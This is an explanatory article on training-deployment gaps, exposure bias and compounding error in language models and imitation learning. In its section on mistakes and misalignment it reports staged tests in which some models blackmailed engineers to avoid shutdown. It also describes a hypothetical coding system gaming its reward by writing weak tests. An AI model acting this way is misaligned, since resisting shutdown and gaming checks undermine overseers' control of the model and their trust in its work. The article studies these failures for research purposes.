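# Exposure bias and training-inference mismatch as a source of misaligned behavior

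## Training conditions, deployment conditions and the gap between them

A training-deployment gap is any systematic difference between the conditions in which developers train an AI model and those in which people use it. Such gaps are common; for example, a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it produced itself. Developers may also reward it for single replies and then release it into conversations of a hundred turns. These gaps are commonly called "training-inference mismatch" (inference is the running of a finished model), although engineers often reserve that term for a narrower numerical problem. "Exposure bias" is the loss of quality that researchers attribute to training only on correct preceding text. Training-deployment gaps matter for AI safety because a model might behave well under the conditions in which its developers trained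 and tested it, but badly elsewhere, even though nobody trained it to behave badly.

### How developers make and use a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it receives a context: the instructions, the user's message, any documents, and its own earlier outputs. From the context it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output y, made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, in reply to a prompt x is therefore a product:

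π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π is the policy, the rule that maps a context to probabilities for the next token. The term comes from reinforcement learning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that the context corresponds to the state and the next token to the action. Each chosen token becomes part of the next context, so a small change in an early choice can lead the model into contexts it would otherwise never have reached.

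The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes development as a series of stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that it predicts the next token better. The preceding tokens always come from the original document, a practice called teacher forcing. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant.

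Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a score for each output makes similar ones more or less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that developers fit to people's preferences between outputs. For tasks with checkable answers, a program can score the outputs instead, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts it as an advantage that such checks remove a component the model could learn to game.

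The developer then combines the model with other software and releases it. The same weights can be used in both a chatbot and an agent. In a chatbot, a person writes, the model replies, and the exchange accumulates in the context. In an agent, the software lets the model call tools such as a web browser or a file system, adds the results to the context, and lets the model continue for many steps with little human oversight.

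Zhao and colleagues sort training methods by who produced the text. Off-policy data comes from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model, while on-policy data comes from the current version. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses off-policy data, while RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks normally use on-policy data. Off-policy data can include solutions that the model would hardly ever have found alone. On-policy data contains the model's own errors in the contexts where they arise, so training can correct them. However, on-policy training does not close every gap between training and deployment, because a model trained only on its own single-turn answers never receives the output of a tool during that training.

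### What can differ

*AI Deception* (2025) defines distributional shift as a significant deviation of the inputs in deployment from those in training or safety evaluation. For a language model the inputs are contexts, so the gap is a difference in how often each context occurs. Let d(s) be the share of steps that the model spends in context s, and b(s) the probability that it behaves badly there. The overall rates of bad behavior are then

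training: Σ d_train(s) · b(s)  deployment: Σ d_deploy(s) · b(s)

The policy is the same in both sums, so b(s) is too, and only the shares change. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of chat contexts and 20% of contexts with tools. If 99% of training is chat and the rest involves tools, the overall rate in training is about 0.3%. If half of deployment involves tools, the rate there is about 10%. A developer who watches only the training average will see a model that almost never misbehaves. Training also offers few opportunities to correct the behavior, because the contexts that elicit it are rare.

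Gaps come in several forms, depending on what differs.

| What differs | In training or testing | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the history | People, another model or an earlier version | The model itself |
| Shape of the episode | One question and one reply, without tools | Many turns, or a long series of tool calls |
| Numerical computation | Probabilities from the software that updates the model | Probabilities from the software that generates text |
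| Whether a test responds | Fixed, recorded data | Surroundings that change with the model's actions |

The numerical gap fits the definition least well. Two programs given the same context can return slightly different probabilities for the next token, and their contexts diverge only after they pick different tokens. This gap can also occur within training, because reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate outputs and another to compute updates.

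The last row concerns tests, where a score against recorded data doesn't show where the model's own actions would have led. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats agents as an especially difficult case of distributional shift because their actions can change the environment and create feedback loops. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small experiment with such a loop. An agent in a simulated grid earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer of them remained. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was competent, it usually cleared the whole grid and then earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Data recorded during the clumsy period would have shown little sign of this problem, because the grid was nearly always full of trees.

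The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. The gap comes partly from unresponsive tests, but also from outdated tests and from models that have trained on the test questions.

### Other explanations for the same behavior

Bad behavior in deployment may come from a flawed reward rather than from a gap between training and deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, describes a hypothetical system that writes code and earns reward according to how many of its changes go live. The system learns to write mediocre tests that its code passes easily. This is specification gaming. The reward already conflicts with the designers' wishes during training, so the system would do the same thing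 even if deployment matched training exactly.

A model may also fail because it lacks the ability. One that cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers will fail in training, in tests and in use. In a less clear-cut case, the model has an ability that does not carry over to new conditions. The 2022 experiments of Shah and colleagues included an agent that had learned in training to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, so the gap between training and test conditions led to plain incompetence.

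Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model learns a goal that fits the training data but differs from the intended one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was correct and the agent played well. Two goals that lead to the same actions throughout training can lead to different actions only in situations that training left out, so goal misgeneralization requires a gap between training and deployment conditions. But the term describes what the model learned, not the difference in conditions, and many gaps lead to no wrong goal.

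A wrong goal can do more harm than a lost ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the effects of actions and one that rates outcomes. Better predictions will make incompetent behavior rarer, but if the ratings are systematically off, they will also make the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes. The sphere-visiting agent is an example of competent failure. It had learned by following an expert partner, and when the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skillfully and accumulated negative reward, whereas standing still would have earned roughly zero.

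### Mistakes and misalignment

A gap between training and deployment conditions can lead to both an arithmetic error and an attempt at blackmail. Suppose an agent spends an hour reconciling accounts and gets one sum wrong early on. If it was trained only on correct histories, it may never have learned to recover, and the wrong figure may spoil later ones. Better arithmetic would prevent this mistake. The blackmail happened in staged tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which some models threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. The scenarios left the models no other way to reach their goals, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real deployments when it published the tests. But the models were able to act otherwise, and greater skill might only have made their threats more effective.

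Shah and colleagues (2025) distinguish misaligned outputs from mistakes by the reasons behind them. A misaligned output causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse, meaning factors in the model or its training that the model could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put such a factor into words, as long as researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity. A mistake happens for reasons outside the model and its training. For example, a model that hasn't been told the user is at a funeral might make a joke about death that would normally be funny.

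Read strictly, this definition is very wide, because a habit of dropping a digit is also inside the model. Shah and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. A workable version adds competence. Behavior is misaligned when the model had the ability and the information to do what its designers intended, but capably did something else that they would not endorse. If it lacked either, the behavior is a mistake. This definition does not require consciousness or malice.

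Shah and colleagues also hold that misalignment is a property of the AI system and not of its deployment setting. This is compatible with a gap between training and deployment being its source, because how a policy would behave in a given context is a fact about the policy even if that context never arises. Training conditions help shape that behavior, and deployment conditions determine whether it has any effect.

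*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias and variance (error = bias² + variance). On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to scatter over several. The paper associates failures dominated by bias with misalignment and compares those dominated by variance to industrial accidents. The split is useful because researchers can estimate both terms from repeated runs without judging the model's motives. But consistency is an imperfect guide to misalignment. A model that always forgets to carry a digit is only mistaken, and if a model resorts to blackmail in one run out of five, those runs are not slips even though its behavior is inconsistent.

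### The argument in four premises

The claim that a gap produces misaligned behavior breaks down into four premises:

1. Training conditions and deployment conditions differ in some stated respect.
2. The behavior appears mainly under the deployment conditions.
3. The difference causes the behavior.
4. Closing the difference removes the behavior.

One of Shah and colleagues' 2022 experiments satisfies all four on a very small scale. An agent in a grid earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. Later in these longer runs the monsters were often all gone, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. When no monsters were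 left, an agent trained on 200-step episodes collected shields only about as often as one acting at random. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved in nearly the same way as the one trained on 200.

Every premise is harder to establish for language models. To show that training and deployment conditions differ, a researcher needs records of what went into training and of how people use the model. Outsiders rarely have these records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed.

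To show that the behavior occurs mainly in deployment, a researcher has to run the same model on matched tasks under both training and deployment conditions and compare the rates. A transcript from deployment shows only that the behavior can occur. If the behavior is equally common under both conditions, the gap between them does not explain it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, recommends this kind of control condition and less reliance on anecdotes.

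Showing causation requires an experiment that varies one factor and holds the rest of training fixed. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in both the kind of feedback and the source of the training text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by studying distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, and varying only which model generates the training text. Training on the student's own text, called on-policy data, consistently helped it with harder variants of its tasks. But the stability of training and the variety of the outputs depended largely on how the training objective measured the distance between student and teacher, and the amount of forgetting depended on the learning rate. In a less controlled comparison, all of these effects could have looked like results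 of on-policy data.

A gap between training and deployment can explain why training failed to stop a behavior without explaining where the behavior came from. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail largely to chat-only safety training, but its explanation also relies on the model falling back on patterns from its pretraining text.

Testing whether closing the gap removes the behavior requires measuring the behavior before and after the gap closes, both in situations that resemble the new training data and in situations that do not. It also requires a comparison with an equal amount of other training, since almost any extra training might help. Even a clean result would not establish whether the gap caused the behavior. Training directly against a behavior can make it rarer whatever its cause, and a behavior that came from a gap may persist after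 the gap closes.

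## Exposure bias and how to measure it

Exposure bias is the loss of quality when a model trained by teacher forcing has to continue its own text. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is, partly because they have measured it in different ways.

### Correct context and self-written context

Let y* be a correct text of T tokens that follows a prompt x. Teacher forcing adjusts the model π to minimize the loss

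L(π) = − Σ log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t), summed over t = 1, …, T

where y*_<t stands for all the correct tokens before position t. The loss is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability. The correct text enters the formula in two places: before the bar it is the target, and after the bar it is the context. Exposure bias concerns only the context.

In free-running generation there is no correct text. The software draws each token from the model's own probabilities,

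ŷ_t ~ π(· | x, ŷ_<t)

and the context ŷ_<t consists of the tokens it drew earlier. As an invented example, take the prompt "The" and the correct continuation "ferry leaves at noon".

| Step | Context in training | Correct token | Context in use | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | ferry | The | ferry |
| 2 | The ferry | leaves | The ferry | leaves |
| 3 | The ferry leaves | at | The ferry leaves | noon |
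| 4 | The ferry leaves at | noon | The ferry leaves noon | today |

Suppose the model gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.92 + 2.30 = 5.52. At the third step, the model puts 0.6 of its probability on tokens other than "at", but the training software supplies "at" anyway. When generating text, the same model happens to draw "noon" and has to continue "The ferry leaves noon", a phrase that hardly any training text contains. It may recover, as it does here with "today", or it may draw another odd token and move further from normal English. The dispute over exposure bias is largely about which outcome is typical.

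### Origin of the claim

Researchers in control and reinforcement learning noticed this kind of mismatch before anyone studied it in neural text generation. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) argued that an early mistake goes back into the network as input and can quickly grow, because the network may then be in a state unlike any in training. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called the problem exposure bias.

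Both teams worked with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and with short outputs such as image captions. Both proposed a new training method that used the model's own predictions, and both reported better scores. But better scores do not show how large the original problem was. Ranzato and colleagues, for instance, also trained directly on their evaluation metric, which could have raised the scores even if exposure bias did no harm.

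### Switching the prefix

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure exposure bias directly. They split the claim into two parts: that a prefix (the text between the prompt and the passage under evaluation) written by the model makes its next words worse, and that this harm grows as the text gets longer. If the claim is right, replacing the model's prefix with human text of the same length should improve what comes next. This is a matched comparison because the model stays the same and only the source of the prefix changes.

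Their main model was a 16-layer Transformer-XL, an early relative of today's language models, trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia text from the wiki-103 dataset. They gave it a 20-token prompt from an article, then a prefix, and had it generate 20 more tokens. The prefix was human text, the model's own text, human text with the words shuffled, or random words.

He and colleagues read the samples and saw no clear difference in quality between the model's continuations of human text and its continuations of its own text. The results with shuffled prefixes were more surprising. One prefix consisted of shuffled words from an article about an Australian air marshal named Headlam, and the model continued it with a fairly normal passage in which another officer replaced Headlam in October 1942. The model produced recognizable sentence structure even after random words.

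They then defined two ratios. EB-M (M for "marginal") compares the quality or diversity of the continuations:

EB-M = score after human prefixes / score after the model's own prefixes

A value of 1.05 would mean that the continuations score 5% better after human text. The scores included BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with reference texts, and backward-BLEU, which measures diversity. One weakness of EB-M is that it doesn't measure whether a continuation fits its prefix. Another is that, within the 20 tokens under evaluation, the model continues its own words even when a human wrote the prefix.

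EB-C (C for "conditional") avoids both problems by looking at a single next token. It measures the distance D between the model's probabilities for that token and the true ones:

EB-C = average D after the model's own prefixes / average D after human prefixes

Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so He and colleagues built an artificial case in which a 16-layer model supplied the true probabilities. They sampled a training set from that model and trained a 4-layer model on the samples. They measured D with total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence, two standard distances between probability distributions. For both ratios, a value above 1 means that self-written text does harm.

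| Ratio | 20-token prefix | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| EB-M, backward-BLEU | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| EB-C, Jensen-Shannon | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled prefix in place of the model's own | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| EB-C, Jensen-Shannon, shuffled prefix in place of the model's own | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

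The model's own text worsened its results by at most about 2% on these measures, and the loss grew with length only on backward-BLEU. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, a later version of the paper, backward-BLEU reached 1.010 at 100 tokens, which is a slight loss of diversity.

The last two rows show that the ratios can detect damage when it is large. Replacing 30% of the tokens in a human prefix with random ones also lowered BLEU by about 10%. When He and colleagues let the model write for a while after a shuffled prefix before scoring the output, the penalty shrank. They call this self-recovery. They hypothesize that the model's own errors are mild enough for it to handle, and that recovery keeps those errors from building up.

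People who rated the continuations from 0 to 5 gave similar results. Continuations of human prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points, or about 3%, higher for consistency with the preceding text. Some of the consistency gap reflects flaws in the prefix itself, which the raters could see. Neither gap clearly grew with length.

A model can have a low ratio and still produce poor text. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignores its context would easily pass their test. They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, and found that most of its EB-C values were below 1, meaning it did better after its own text than after ground-truth text. But its developers acknowledged that its output was worse overall than that of ordinary teacher-forced models.

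### Measuring accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different definition. They treated text generation as imitation of an expert, which they call the oracle, o. The model's error in a given context is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the oracle's probabilities and the model's:

KL(o ‖ π) = Σ o(w) · log [o(w) / π(w)], summed over every possible next token w

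Let ε be the average error per token when the oracle writes the context, and R the total error over l tokens when the model writes it. If self-written context made no difference, R would be l × ε. The excess is therefore

excess error = (R − l·ε) / (l·ε)

For example, if ε is 0.5, then 100 tokens should produce a total error of 50. If the total on self-written text is 70, the excess is 40%. Arora and colleagues attribute this excess to exposure bias.

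Their test model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the oracle was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They gave the model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and let it extend them to a total length of up to 512 tokens. The excess grew almost linearly with length, so the total error grew nearly quadratically. The theoretical worst case is also quadratic, but the measured errors were far smaller. At 512 tokens, the worst case would be a total error of 512 times l × ε, whereas an excess of 61% means a total of only 1.6 times l × ε.

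The excess depended heavily on how the software picked each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and beam search keeps several likely sequences and chooses the best. Sampling draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the draw more random, while top-k and top-p sampling exclude unlikely tokens.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
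|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Top-p sampling | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The paper also gives a figure of over 70% for greedy decoding. The greedy text was plainly defective. After a prompt about a Civil War blockade, the model repeatedly wrote that the blockade was broken on 23 December.

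The same GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, the standard score for a language model, is the exponential of the average teacher-forcing loss on held-out human text. Every context used to compute it is correct, so it doesn't measure what the model does after its own mistakes. In Arora and colleagues' data, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on human contexts, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own contexts. A developer who selects models by perplexity could miss this kind of failure.

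### Why the two measures disagree

EB-C and excess error both divide the error on self-written context by the error on correct context, but EB-C does this at a single position and excess error does it over a whole passage. An EB-C of 1.02 corresponds to an excess of 2% at that position. He and colleagues found an excess of 1% to 3% with plain sampling, while Arora and colleagues found 39%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

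He and colleagues tested prefixes of up to 100 tokens, so a decline that begins later would not appear in their results.

The distance measures also differ in that total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence have an upper limit, while KL divergence has none. Suppose the oracle gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.01. That token adds 1.96 to the KL divergence and 0.245 to the total variation. If the model's probability falls to 0.0001, the KL figure rises to 4.26 and the total variation figure only to 0.250. A few contexts in which the model gives the right token almost no probability can therefore dominate Arora and colleagues' total and barely change EB-C. Which measure is better depends on the use. A few such contexts may not matter much in a long passage where the goal is fluent prose, but one may be enough to make the answer to a calculation wrong.

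The most important difference between the two studies may be where they get the true probabilities. In He and colleagues' artificial case, these came from the model that had generated all of the training data. Arora and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-2 with one that had extra training on Wikipedia, so some of the error reflects a difference in subject and style. Their oracle, which supplies the reference probabilities, is also a language model trained by teacher forcing. When the test model generates unusual text, the oracle's probabilities are a doubtful standard because it was trained on little such text either.

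Decoding also complicates the measurement, because greedy decoding would make text unusual even if exposure bias did not exist. The teacher-forcing loss trains a model to match the frequencies of human text. Sampling reproduces those frequencies, but greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. If people choose one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a perfect model decoded greedily will choose the first word every time.

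Arora and colleagues reply, in effect, that the decoding method doesn't change the error on correct contexts, so if a method produces better text, the improvement must be linked to less accumulation of error. This is reasonable, but their quality measures all count either repetition or vocabulary, and extra randomness improves both almost automatically. At temperature 1.2, where the scores were among the best, the model wrote about General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish". Beam search also had more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition, so excess error and repetition do not always rise together.

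Bad text alone is not evidence of exposure bias. *MixCE* (2023) notes that researchers disagree about what makes generated text bland, incoherent or repetitive. Some blame noise in the training data. Others blame the function that language models use to compute probabilities, which never returns exactly zero and so gives every token, even an absurd one, some chance of appearing.

### Exposure bias as a failure to generalize

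Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questions whether exposure bias is a separate defect. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so the teacher-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole correct text. In the ferry example, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.004, and −log 0.004 is 5.52. Using correct prefixes therefore follows from the rules of probability once the developer decides to make the training texts as likely as possible, and is not a shortcut.

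He et al. point out that minimizing the teacher-forcing loss also minimizes the KL divergence between the distributions of human text and model-generated text. If training succeeded completely, the two distributions would be the same, so the model would see the same distribution of prefixes in training and generation. They also argue that a teacher-forced model should be best at continuing the openings it generates most often, since those are also the most common in its training data. To get an EB-C of 1.8, they had to build a toy model by hand that was worst at continuing the opening it generated most often.

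Schmidt defines exposure bias as a lack of generalization according to some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated one. On this view, exposure bias exists only because training is imperfect. A model has limited data and has to generalize to contexts it has never seen, including its own odd sentences. Many proposed remedies would then work as regularization, meaning changes to training that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely.

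Schmidt's experiments on a million sentences from books fit this account. An ordinary model had a loss of 47.65 per sentence on its training data and 53.01 on new sentences. When 1% of the words in the training contexts came from the model instead of the correct text (a simple form of scheduled sampling), the training loss rose to 48.08 and the loss on new sentences fell to 52.90, which is the usual effect of regularization. The effect is small, however, and loss on human sentences does not measure how the change affected text the model generates from its own output.

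Schmidt's argument changes the diagnosis more than the practical problem. No real model fits human text perfectly, and the loss barely penalizes a model for giving nonsense a small probability. If a model moves 1% of its probability from sensible tokens to nonsense, the loss rises by only about 0.01 per token, because it is computed on human text, which contains no nonsense. But a passage of several hundred sampled tokens will almost certainly include some. The argument does suggest that exposure bias should shrink as models generalize better.

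### Larger and newer models

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, provide evidence on that prediction for models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as Arora and colleagues' GPT-2. They compared log loss, the average negative log probability a model assigns to each token of human text, with entropy, the same average over the model's own text. The two should be equal if the model's text has the same statistics as human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found that, in GPT-2 and a recurrent network, entropy rises as the text gets longer.

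Cao and colleagues tested four families of models, mostly base models. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution, and continued it up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly along the passage, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. This supports the claim that the harm grows with length, in much larger models and over passages about ten times as long as He and colleagues' prefixes. The support is indirect because entropy measures uncertainty rather than mistakes, although earlier studies found that generation errors increase along with it.

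Increasing model size did very little to reduce the difference between entropy and log loss on articles and stories. Across the text datasets, the difference shrank roughly as model size to the power of −0.05, and in the newer families the exponent was about −0.13. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the difference by a factor of ten would take a model ten billion times larger. Size helped moderately with code, where the exponent was about −0.3.

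Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which text goes off course whenever the language model generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such a token shrinks with the number of training tokens m as m^(1/α − 1). For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times more data makes the chance ten times smaller. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, and more data hardly helps because there are always new rare words. This fits Schmidt's diagnosis, since the cause is a failure to generalize from rare examples, but it gives reason to doubt that scale alone will fix the problem in prose.

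Post-training helps explain why current assistants can write long, coherent answers despite this finding. Instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model to follow requests, lowered the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect. Users therefore see stable text, but the model has lost some of its variety. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction without this loss is possible in principle, given an accurate way to predict future entropy, though their procedure requires too much computation to be practical.

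Other recent measurements suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a student model for images and text to imitate a teacher and measured the KL divergence between them on responses of more than 100 tokens. The accumulated error was larger when the student continued its own text, and the difference grew with length. But both figures are running totals, so the difference would grow even if each token added the same amount to it.

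In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025), a model that cleans up speech did considerably worse when given its own audio tokens than when given correct ones. The gap was larger for models that predict several tokens at each moment, which gives them more chances to get one wrong. *S²LMR* (2026) reports little exposure bias in a system that picks relevant passages out of a long document one after another. Training had left such a wide margin between right and wrong passages that small flaws in earlier choices rarely changed the next one. Training on the system's own noisy choices did more harm, especially in longer documents.

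The results of He and colleagues show that teacher forcing need not lead to runaway errors, since their model recovered from damaged text. Their numbers do not apply to current assistants or agents. A Wikipedia-style continuation can get a date wrong with no noticeable drop in its BLEU score, whereas an agent that misreads a file name may spend an hour on the wrong file. Most current assistants have also had reinforcement learning on their own outputs, so they have seen more than just correct text in training. Experiments that put known errors into such a model's context could test whether it still does worse after its own mistakes.

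## How small errors compound over a long task

Whether a model recovers from its own mistakes matters more on longer tasks. The main results on how much damage these mistakes can do come from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded examples. Teacher forcing is a form of imitation learning in which the expert is the writer of the training text.

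### The quadratic bound

A task has T steps, and T is its horizon. At each step the system is in a state s, which for a robot might be a camera image and for a language model is the context. The expert follows a policy π* and the learner a policy π. Every action has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the total cost to expect over the T steps when π chooses the actions. The simplest training method, behavior cloning, fits the learner to the expert's actions in the states that the expert visited. Let ε be the learner's error rate in those states, meaning the probability that it picks a different action from the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had published a year earlier:

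J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound has two factors of T because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the calculation. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it incurs a loss on all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about T²ε, and the loss can never exceed T.

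The bound holds for any cost function in this range. If harmful actions cost 1 and all others cost 0, it limits the number of harmful actions by a learner that copies a harmless expert. But it is only an upper limit, and it does not imply that a learner in unfamiliar states will do harm rather than make harmless mistakes.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example that Kääriäinen constructed in 2006, in which a model predicts each output of a sequence from the one before. The model has an error rate of ε when the previous output is correct. On its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes is

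T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 28.7 mistakes. If errors did not affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε = 1.

Suppose a model's correct output is always a copy of the previous bit, and the model miscopies 1% of the time. In training, the previous bit is always right, so 1% of outputs are wrong. In use, the model copies its own previous output, so one error makes every later output wrong until another error flips the bit back. The chance of a wrong output is 1% at step 1, 9% at step 10 and 43% at step 100.

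The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for ε = 0.01 under this example and two simpler assumptions, next to the bound.

| Steps (T) | Errors have no later effect | Kääriäinen's example | First error ruins the rest | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 901 | 10,000 |

The number of mistakes grows almost quadratically only while the task is much shorter than 1/ε steps, which is 100 here. Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the mistakes in Kääriäinen's example by 3.6. In very long tasks the growth becomes linear, because a learner can make at most one mistake per step. At 100 steps the bound already allows a mistake at every step, so it is no longer useful to a developer.

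Some problems do reach quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound in general. However, the example Ross and Bagnell used to prove this shows what a policy with error rate ε could do, not what a sensible learner would do with real data. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a learner that clones a single recorded run in that example makes no mistakes. They therefore proved a limit that applies to every learning method. With |S| possible states and N recorded runs, there are always problems on which the learner falls short of the expert by an amount of order |S|T²/N. Letting the learner question the expert during the task does not help in these worst cases.

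Errors can grow with the square of the task's length because the learner has no way to recover from a mistake. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain that each step adds a chance of about |S|/N of reaching a state for which the learner never saw the expert's action. By step t, the chance of having gone wrong is about |S|t/N, and summing this over a task of T steps gives growth proportional to T². If the learner knows in advance how each action changes its surroundings, it can plan a recovery, and the worst-case growth falls to T^1.5. For 100 steps, that means a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

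### DAgger and the cost of recovery

Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they hold few examples of how to recover from one. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method that supplies such examples, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, let the expert choose each action with probability βᵢ and the current learner π̂ᵢ choose it otherwise. Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, the learner makes every choice after that.
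3. Run this mixture through the task several times and record every state it visits.
4. Ask the expert for the correct action in each recorded state.
5. Add these pairs of states and actions to D, and keep all the earlier ones.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that performs best on validation data.

Step 4 matters most because the learner's actions determine which states the run reaches, while the expert provides the action the learner should have taken in each one. The method keeps the old data, so it builds up a collection of the states the learner is likely to reach.

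If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy over all the states visited in training, including those the learner reached by mistake, whereas earlier it was the error rate in the expert's states. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward.

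In the proof, the learner acts for the first few steps, then hands over to the expert, who finishes the task. Delaying the handover by one step makes a difference only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and each disagreement adds at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such delays, so the total added is at most uTε. This bound holds only because ε is measured on states that the learner itself reaches.

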